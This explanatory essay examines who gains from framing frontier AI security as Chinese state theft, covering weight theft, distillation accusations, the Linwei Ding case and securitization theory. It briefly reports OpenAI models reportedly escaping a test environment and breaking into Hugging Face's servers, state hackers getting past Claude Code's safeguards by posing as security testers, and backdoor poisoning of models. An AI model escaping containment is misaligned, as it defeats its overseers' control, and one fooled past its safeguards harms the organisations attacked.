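# Who gains from presenting frontier AI security as a problem of Chinese state theft

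## The claim that China will steal frontier AI, and three questions it raises

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the designs and know-how behind them, from theft, sabotage and misuse. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train these models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the United States, developers, officials, investors and campaigners often make the case for protection by arguing that the Chinese state, or Chinese firms close to it, will otherwise steal the technology. The state-theft framing means presenting frontier AI security chiefly as a defence against such theft.

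Many people who present frontier AI security as a problem of Chinese state theft stand to gain if others accept that framing, and some who dismiss it stand to gain too. Whether that should lower anyone's trust in the warning depends on what a thief would actually get and on the warning's exact claims.

### What a stolen copy is good for

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. They start out random. During training, the developer's software has the model make predictions on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve them. The trained weights hold nearly everything the model can do, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models instead.

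The Greek news site Newsit, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, gave two reasons why those secret copies are worth stealing. The first is that training a model takes huge computing facilities, specialist staff and billions of dollars, and a thief gets much of the result without paying for it. The second is that the thief escapes the developer's restrictions. A customer who asks a commercial model for help with a cyberattack may be refused and lose their account, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and has no account for the developer to close.

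Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. The London think tank Chatham House, in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), described open-weight AI as something you can run yourself "provided you have the hardware", and the same is true of a stolen model. A team of state hackers could manage with a modest cluster, but a company serving millions of users would need many more chips, and China is short of advanced ones. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, according to leaked remarks in the AI policy newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. His figure is for training, which a thief with stolen weights could skip. The shortage therefore makes a finished model more tempting to steal, but it also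 limits how widely the thief could use it.

A shortage of engineers is probably the smaller obstacle. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*, which also put American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. These researchers could easily run somebody else's model. Building the next one would be harder, because weights don't include an account of how the developer made them, so a stolen copy falls behind as newer models appear. The same episode put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. On that measure, a single theft gains around half a year, unless the thief puts the model to use at once or uses it to speed up research at home.

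People use "stealing AI" to mean three different acts. Weight theft is copying a model's weights from its developer's systems without permission, by intrusion or through an insider. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which copies no weights. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers an advisory in which US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The third act is theft of other trade secrets about the technology around the model, such as chip designs or the software that runs a data centre.

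### Existence, size and remedy

The warning combines three claims. The first, about existence, is that the Chinese state, or somebody working for it, is able and willing to steal frontier AI. The second, about size, is that this danger is large compared with the other dangers of AI. The third, about remedy, is that a particular policy should follow.

Statements that the threat exists are often narrower than they sound. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. His claim is about weak American security and leaves open whether anyone in Beijing has decided to steal the weights.

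Evidence about China alone cannot show how large the threat of Chinese theft is compared with other threats. Chatham House published its comment in July 2026, the same week as news that OpenAI's own models had reportedly escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. That incident involved no Chinese theft. The think tank argued that sanctions over intellectual property and bans on Chinese models determine who may have AI but do very little about what the AI does. Someone could believe every allegation of Chinese espionage and still agree. Criminals, disloyal employees and other governments might also want the model weights, and a developer that guards against one of them partly guards against the rest.

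People who agree about the threat disagree about the remedy. Transformer wanted the US government to respond to Chinese progress on national-security grounds, but it doubted that sanctions on companies that distill American models would achieve much. It preferred export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad. Even if the threat exists, the case for either policy also depends on whether it would hinder China in particular and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Export controls do not make OpenAI's servers more secure. At best they limit what a thief could do with a stolen copy. A law requiring tighter security would address the theft itself, but not chip smuggling.

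### What China would want, and why it might hesitate

The fullest recent statement of China's motive comes from Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In April 2026 he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said China may want to take model weights, the algorithms and tacit knowledge used in training, and chips. He saw two benefits for China, a stronger domestic industry and weaker American markets and influence.

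Until recently, he said, China had limited reasons to bother. That was changing because the leading models had begun to give an advantage in finding flaws in software. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that outsiders at the time could not simply try; if China wanted to know what it could do, it would have to steal it. He added that the companies were sitting on a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities. (A spy who wanted those would not need the weights at all, only the list.)

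Lohn then gave reasons to doubt that China would steal the models, which people who warn about theft tend to leave out. American companies are racing to build the most capable system regardless of cost, and Lohn warned against assuming that China is doing the same. Chinese developers aim for wide adoption, with free models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing blocks American AI services at its own firewall, and the US commerce secretary told the Senate that month that it had bought none of the American chips made available by looser export rules. Chinese officials may also fear depending on a technology that an opponent could cut off or booby-trap. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in models with just 250 documents, and code that leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product, so Beijing would have reason to distrust a stolen American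 model.

Lohn called the incentives "mixed", though he had no doubt that China was actively acquiring the technology. His evidence was the recruitment of researchers, the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, and distillation, none of which is weight theft. He made a good case that the motive is growing, but gave no instance of anyone trying to steal a frontier developer's weights.

He proposed mandatory security standards for large developers and more money for the office that enforces chip controls. He also called for visas and a warmer welcome for foreign researchers, arguing that the United States keeps most of the talent it attracts. He applied the theft argument to the companies that use it, too, saying that Congress should demand assurances that AI developers can protect the technology before giving them energy, financial backing and regulatory relief.

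### What has come to light

As of December 2026, nobody had publicly proved that the Chinese state stole a frontier developer's weights. This lack of proof is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, and it is not evidence that one has. A victim may never notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company or intelligence agency that did notice could have reasons to keep quiet.

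The evidence that a theft could succeed is much stronger. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* explains that this is enough to deter criminals but may not stop a capable state. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had itself acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps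 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

State hackers have also found an easier way to use American models than stealing them. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The hackers got past the safeguards by presenting their commands as legitimate security testing. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed who was behind the attacks, and the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation". If Anthropic was right, the episode is evidence of hostile intent and of a desire to use American models, but the group got what it needed without stealing the weights.

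### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence from his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, promising investors an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

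The files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips and its other chip systems, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The Justice Department's description does not mention model weights, so Ding stole trade secrets about the infrastructure used to build AI models rather than the models themselves.

Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024, and by February 2025 the indictment had grown to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. At a hearing that April, Judge Vince Chhabria signalled he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's case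 page for *USA v. Ding*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington used almost the same words in its brief *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

That description lasted until August, when Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and let the seven for theft stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Dates mattered to the ruling because the judge asked what Ding had known or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, one of the prosecution's main links to the state, came in late 2023, months after the uploads. Chhabria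 wrote that by the end of that year Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in it the secrets.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

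In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to the incubator. The department accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

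The case is therefore real but partial evidence that the problem exists. An insider at one of the world's richest technology companies stole valuable AI secrets and planned to use them in China. The Chinese state's involvement remains unproved, but it has not been disproved either. The jury found the defendant guilty on the espionage charges, and an appeals court may yet agree. The case doesn't show how large the problem is. As for remedy, closer monitoring inside Google might have caught the uploads, which went on for about a year, but chip export controls probably would not have.

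### Who has a stake

The groups that may gain from the framing include frontier developers, their investors, defence and intelligence agencies, think tanks that study the threat, and AI safety advocates who want the law to require better security. Those with reasons to play the threat down include chip sellers such as Nvidia, companies and investors that build on open-weight models, and the Chinese developers and government accused of theft. China's commerce ministry said in October that the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. Some groups, such as frontier developers, belong in both lists. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that proper protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting what employees can access, and Gupta noted that such steps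 could slow the companies' work on new models.

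## How an issue becomes a security threat: securitization theory applied to AI

People who warn of Chinese theft gain from the warning only if others accept it. In political science, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies measures beyond ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School.

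In securitization theory, whether something is a security issue depends on how people treat it, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Road accidents kill many more Americans than terrorists do, but Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in response to terrorism. If a country treats something as a threat to its survival, somebody must have made a persuasive case, though the case may be wrong and the person who made it may not have believed it.

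### The five parts of a security claim

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) breaks the theory into five parts. A securitizing actor claims that there is an existential threat, meaning a danger to the survival of something, which is called the referent object. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the actor can take extraordinary measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. According to the academic website E-International Relations, until the audience accepts the claim, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

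A good example is the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up through a 2018 defence law. The commission published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). All five parts appear in the report's short opening letter, written by the commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, former deputy defence secretary Robert Work.

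The actor is the commission, a group of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose them, according to The Washington Times (2021). Buzan and his colleagues thought a claim was more likely to succeed if the speaker had authority, and few groups could have had more authority on this subject.

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work presented China as the main threat. They called it "an AI peer in many areas" and took seriously its ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade. They also mentioned criminals and terrorists, but not theft. China worried them because it was getting good at AI by itself. The state-theft framing is therefore narrower than the general warning about Chinese AI, and a person can believe either without the other. It also points to different remedies,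 because a country that fears being overtaken will want to build faster, while one that fears theft will want better security.

The referent object is the United States, specifically its "prosperity, security, and welfare". Elsewhere in the report, the commission said that American "technological predominance" was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, a passage that ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes. The theory in its strict form requires a threat to survival, and a country can lose predominance and still survive. Schmidt and Work connected predominance to survival by arguing that AI tools may be "weapons of first resort" in future wars and that only a country with plenty of AI could defend itself against them.

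NSCAI's *The Final Report* sets out the commission's legal duty to make recommendations to the president and Congress, who were its audience. Schmidt and Work said their task was to "convince the leaders in the U.S. government". They wanted $40 billion for AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip-making. They also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council modelled on the National Security Council, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years ahead.

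Schmidt and Work also pressed for speed, writing that America's room for manoeuvre was shrinking and that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending". This is the clearest securitizing move in the letter. They wanted readers to set aside ordinary political questions, whether the government should subsidise an industry and whether it can afford to, because of the danger.

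### Whether the measures are extraordinary

The commission, however, worked within the rules. NSCAI supplied draft legislation that Congress could debate and draft executive orders that the president could decline to sign. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The vote does not prove that the audience accepted the claim about China, because senators could have supported the subsidies solely in response to a chip shortage, which Schmidt and Work themselves said had cost one American carmaker about $2.5 billion.

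Most of what the US government has done about AI theft looks ordinary too. The advisory in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation doesn't require anyone to act. Banks and power companies have shared information about cyberattacks with the government for years. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also see the duty to report on the training and testing of large models, in President Biden's 2023 executive order, as ordinary, because drug makers and aircraft manufacturers follow similar rules. By contrast, they think a system for the government to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence might also need it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which later heard Lohn's testimony,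 proposed such a programme in 2024.

If securitization requires extraordinary measures, then AI theft has hardly been securitized. Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, thinks this requirement is a weakness of the theory. In *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (2015), she pointed out that plenty of security policy is unexceptional, and objected that scholars had set the test for successful securitization themselves. She later offered a looser test in E-International Relations' *Interview – Rita Floyd*, distinguishing "merely" rhetorical securitization, where an audience tacitly consents to a claim, from full securitization, where the speaker, or someone under the speaker's power, also changes behaviour. By that standard, an advisory that changes nothing is only rhetorical, while a rule that makes a developer isolate its systems is full securitization,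 even if the procedure behind it is routine. The French scholar Didier Bigo goes further and locates security largely in the routine work of security professionals.

Floyd's looser test suits the question of who gains, because a company benefits as much from a subsidy passed by an ordinary vote as from the same subsidy granted by emergency decree.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

An actor can also present AI as a security problem without naming an enemy, so scholars distinguish threat-based from risk-based securitization. In the threat-based form, a definite adversary is about to cause harm, and the remedy is to defend against it, if necessary in secret or without the usual constraints. In the risk-based form, certain conditions could lead to harm, and the remedy is to manage them with safety margins, monitoring and regulation. In ordinary politics, people instead treat security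 as one good to trade off against others. People could frame much of what they say about weight theft as a threat ("China is coming for our models"), a risk ("Valuable files on badly protected servers tend to leak") or a matter of ordinary politics ("How much should a company spend on security?").

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used this distinction to study 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages using a list of 30 codes. They applied "security" most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk", 1,135 times. They applied "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

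They mainly compare an NSCAI report with Biden's 2023 order. They counted 696 references to China in the NSCAI report. The figures below are each code's share of all codings in a document.

| Code | NSCAI report | Biden's 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Risk was the largest code in Biden's order, at 42.24 percent. The authors took the NSCAI text as a case of threat-based securitization and the order as a case of the risk-based kind, and suggested that the difference came from the institutions, since a national security commission will tend to find national security threats. They also considered whether it came from the party in power, because most of the threat-based texts dated from Donald Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to say. (Their bibliography lists the commission's interim report of November 2019, so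 these are not figures for the 2021 letter.)

The difference between the documents is large, but the percentages reflect a document's subject at least as much as the alarm in its tone. A third text in the study, a Congressional Research Service report called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, scored 43.7 percent for militarization, about four times the NSCAI figure. The Service's briefings for lawmakers are known for their neutral tone, so the report presumably scored high because a briefing on military AI has to discuss the military.

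The findings also call for caution because the count of 696 is not adjusted for the report's length, and the study does not mention a second person coding the same texts to check the labels. The two authors chose the texts themselves, so the proportions cannot represent American debate as a whole. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and has an obvious interest in its conclusion that governments should manage AI risks cooperatively instead of fighting adversaries.

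Even a perfect version of this method could show only that the commission wrote about China as an adversary, not whether Congress was persuaded, whether the commissioners were sincere, or whether China was in fact a threat.

### When humanity is the thing in danger

Most of the technical and scientific texts treated humanity as the referent object. Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization, a claim broad enough to organise many smaller security claims beneath it. In the best-known example, a one-sentence statement from 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an investment firm, whose 2024 essay presented the United States as the referent object and China as the threat.

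Claims that humanity is under threat seem harder to sustain than claims that a nation is. Buzan and Wæver suggested that this is because a nation has a clear outsider to define itself against. In his doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined earlier attempts to rally states against threats to humanity and blamed their failure on rivalry between the great powers. If he is right, states may never accept a real threat as a security issue, which is the opposite mistake from accepting a false alarm.

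The two kinds of claim can conflict. If Washington and Beijing each fear losing a race, they have reason to cut corners on safety and to avoid agreements that might slow them down. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine one country attacking another's data centres to stop it from completing a decisive AI system.

The paper uses weight security as an example of the two claims agreeing. If the US government makes AI companies protect their weights to keep them from China, the same protection also keeps them from terrorists and criminals, so people who care nothing for American primacy may still benefit. The paper compares this to the US decision to end its biological weapons programme. By the paper's account, that decision was meant to stop such weapons spreading to adversaries and left everyone a little safer. Someone worried about AI in general therefore has a practical reason to talk about China,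 if China is what the audience will listen to.

### China's own security claims

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They used a computer to map which words occur near each other. In the American texts, the best-connected word was "risk", which linked directly to about 39 percent of the other words on the map. In the European texts, it was "high risk", a legal category for regulated products. In the Chinese texts, it was *anquan*, which means both safety and security and appeared most distinctively alongside "stability".

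The paper concludes that the three governments use similar words for different things, so when a Chinese official talks to an American about AI safety, the official may mean social order. That is plausible for China, but the claim about the United States is weakly supported. The paper says American officials treat safety as an engineering matter, on the grounds that "safety" is most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". But each of those two words appears in only 15 of the overlapping 15-word stretches the program examined, which is the number a single use would produce. "Stability" appears in 135, equivalent to about nine uses.

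The prominence of "risk" suggests that American AI policy has not been only about adversaries. But the American example Guo and Zhang name is Biden's order, the same text that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found to be full of "risk", so the two studies are not independent evidence. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials do.

The Chinese government also makes security claims. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that Beijing was securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about depending on foreign technology helped this effort, as did the ruling party's concern for its own survival. Zeng thought the effort might backfire by turning China's AI industry inward and damaging its hopes of leading the field. Beijing's blocking of American AI services, which Lohn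 described in his testimony, would fit that pattern.

Adam Bartley has since written that the Communist Party is tightening its control over strategic technologies, and that local governments and private firms face pressure to serve national security goals. The more closely Chinese firms must follow the state, the harder it is to tell whether a thief working for a firm is also working for the state. American prosecutors faced a similar difficulty in the case of Linwei Ding.

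Security claims on one side can also prompt claims on the other. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a state takes precautions, other states cannot tell whether these are defensive, and they respond with their own until everyone is less safe. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes this as a classic example of the uncontrolled effects that the Copenhagen School feared from security talk. American chip controls may well be defensive, but to an official in Beijing they look like proof that China must have its own chips.

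### Race and the image of the enemy

Threat-based securitization needs an enemy, and people can define that enemy too broadly. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of domination by Asians. It does so partly by presenting a contest between governments as a clash of civilisations. McInerney cites, for example, an American journalist who attributed China's AI advantage to Confucius and to the supposed docility of Chinese citizens.

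The argument most relevant to theft is that such talk makes ordinary Chinese people and Chinese Americans look like extensions of the Chinese state. McInerney's main case is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to catch economic spies that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to an MIT Technology Review investigation that McInerney cites, it grew to cover almost any case with a connection to China, and 88 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove discrimination, since even a fairly run programme against Chinese espionage would probably charge many people with ties to China. The programme's expansion beyond espionage is stronger evidence. The judge in the Ding case expressed a similar concern.

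McInerney collected articles through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and selected the relevant ones. This is enough to establish that the rhetoric appears in prominent places, but not how common it is or whether China steals AI. Even an accurate warning about the Chinese government can lead people to suspect innocent engineers.

### Weak points in the theory

The theory fits the NSCAI letter well because the letter is a single public appeal by powerful people. But McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, criticized the framework for concentrating on the speech of dominant actors and the moment when they intervene. Worry about Chinese AI theft has built up slowly through indictments, advisories, leaked security ratings and company risk reports, rather than from any one speech. The theory also has trouble accounting for influence exerted in private, since an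 intelligence agency that knows of a theft may change policy by telling only a few officials.

The audience's role is another difficulty. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes that the Copenhagen School treats the audience as people who only grant or refuse acceptance. Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions in the theory. One tension is that calling something a security issue is supposed to be enough to make it one, yet an audience must also agree.

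A speaker may have several audiences who want different things. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts on a call that "we are at war with China" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Analysts cannot authorise emergency measures, but they can recommend Palantir's shares. An account of who gains has to identify the audience for each claim, because one that fails in Congress may still succeed with investors.

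### When a security claim is justified

The Copenhagen School was wary of securitization because it lets governments escape ordinary limits. Floyd (2019) thinks it is sometimes right. In *Just Initiation of Securitization*, she draws on the philosophy of just war to argue that only objective existential threats can justify exceptional measures, so a persuasive speech is not enough.

The issue also has to threaten something that deserves protection, and the actor must sincerely intend to deal with the threat. The measures must not do more harm than they prevent and must be more likely to succeed than milder ones. In a later chapter, *When is securitization morally required* (2024), Floyd argued that securitization can become a duty, but only as a last resort.

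These conditions separate questions about the theft of frontier AI that the public argument usually treats as one. The lives at risk from an AI-assisted attack on hospitals would be a legitimate reason for emergency measures, while a developer's profits, or an American lead for its own sake, would be doubtful ones. Before taking emergency measures, the United States could try mandatory security standards, which are milder. Floyd treats sincerity and the reality of the threat as separate conditions, so a lobbyist who exaggerates a danger for money fails the sincerity condition even if the danger is real.

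Floyd's first condition, that the threat be real, is the hardest to apply. *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, a master's thesis (Rataj 2022), objects that deciding whether a threat is real means judging another state's capabilities and intentions, which are usually very uncertain. With AI theft, there is more uncertainty about whether Beijing wants the model weights enough to steal them than about what China's hackers can do.

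## How the meaning of AI theft widened to include distillation

Nobody has publicly proved that the Chinese state copied a frontier developer's weights, but American officials now say Chinese AI theft is already happening on an industrial scale. They usually mean distillation, in which a Chinese company trains its own model on answers it gets through an American developer's ordinary commercial service.

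Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives Google's Gemini Flash models as an example. Helen Toner, who runs the Georgetown centre where Lohn works and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators at the hearing, titled "Stealth Stealing", that distillation is "not inherently nefarious".

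### From "distilled" to "stole"

The public accusations began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared.

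On 12 February 2026 OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to the House select committee on China. It said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and had written code to collect answers for distillation. In the passage most newspapers reported, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to The News. The next day the Foundation for Defense of Democracies summarised the letter in a brief, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), which also said DeepSeek was continuing "to steal from ChatGPT".

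Anthropic published its own accusations on 23 February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. The company said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. The post refers to "attacks" and "illicit" extraction but never uses the words "theft" or "steal". Others used stronger language. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating "corporate law", when Anthropic had alleged breaches of its own rules.

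The White House took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation by entities based mainly in China. He conceded in the memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But in a post on X, he said the campaigns were meant "to steal American AI", according to MeriTalk.

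That same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). A House China committee report, which Bloomberg saw before publication, recommended that the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage" (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*).

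In a June letter, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, more than the three February campaigns combined. In July, Kratsios made a similar accusation about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that by September, when US agencies issued their joint advisory, Anthropic was citing nearly 200 million exchanges.

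China's foreign ministry called the April claims groundless. At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They made no firm commitments. That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft". Both governments have accepted that some distillation is not theft, but they disagree about where theft begins.

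The accusations also shifted the charge of theft from the Chinese state to Chinese companies. Anthropic traced its three campaigns to private firms. The House bill orders an assessment of which foreign government agencies, "if any", have given distillers material help, so its sponsors evidently considered the question open. Chinese documents show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but a government can promote a common technique without telling anyone to open false accounts.

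### What 16 million exchanges measure

The February total conceals large differences between the three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | coding, tool use |

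(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) DeepSeek, the company that started the alarm, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges. Legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj emphasized this small share in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). He pointed out that DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest, and suggested that its use of Claude may have been close to what every AI company does.

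That inference is shaky because Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it detected and could attribute. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of harvesting answers from its models, but it gave no comparable count. DeepSeek could have distilled very little, or it could have distilled mostly from models other than Claude.

Even a complete count of exchanges would not show how much a company learned, because an exchange can range from a one-line reply to a long piece of working code. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can improve a model in a different way from copying Claude's own answers. It also asked Claude for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, presumably so that its own models could steer conversations away from them. Those exchanges count toward the total, though they would not make a model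 better at mathematics. A strong research team will also get more out of the same good examples than a weak one will.

The count also depends on Anthropic's own attributions, which outsiders cannot check. The company said it had "high confidence" in them, having matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. This is good evidence if accurate. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

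Reuters has since supplied some independent evidence from a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies automating the process, and specialists preparing the results for training smaller Chinese models. The review is strong evidence that distillation is widespread in China, but it does not confirm that fraudulent accounts were used or show how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models.

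### Whether distillation is theft in law

Sokhansanj went through the branches of American law that might make distillation a kind of theft and found that most of them fit badly.

Copyright protects a model's software code, which a distiller never sees. It doesn't protect the model's answers unless they involve enough human authorship, because an AI system cannot legally be an author. Patents don't help either, because distilling a model does not by itself use a patented method, and the American developers have not claimed that it does.

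Trade secrets are a harder case. The law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer keeps its weights and training methods secret, but it sells the model's answers to anyone with an account. Developers' best argument is that someone who asks millions of coordinated questions learns things about the model that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a public website. Sokhansanj distinguished that case because it concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Still, the court allowed the claim even though any visitor could get a single quote, just as any customer can get a single answer from Claude.

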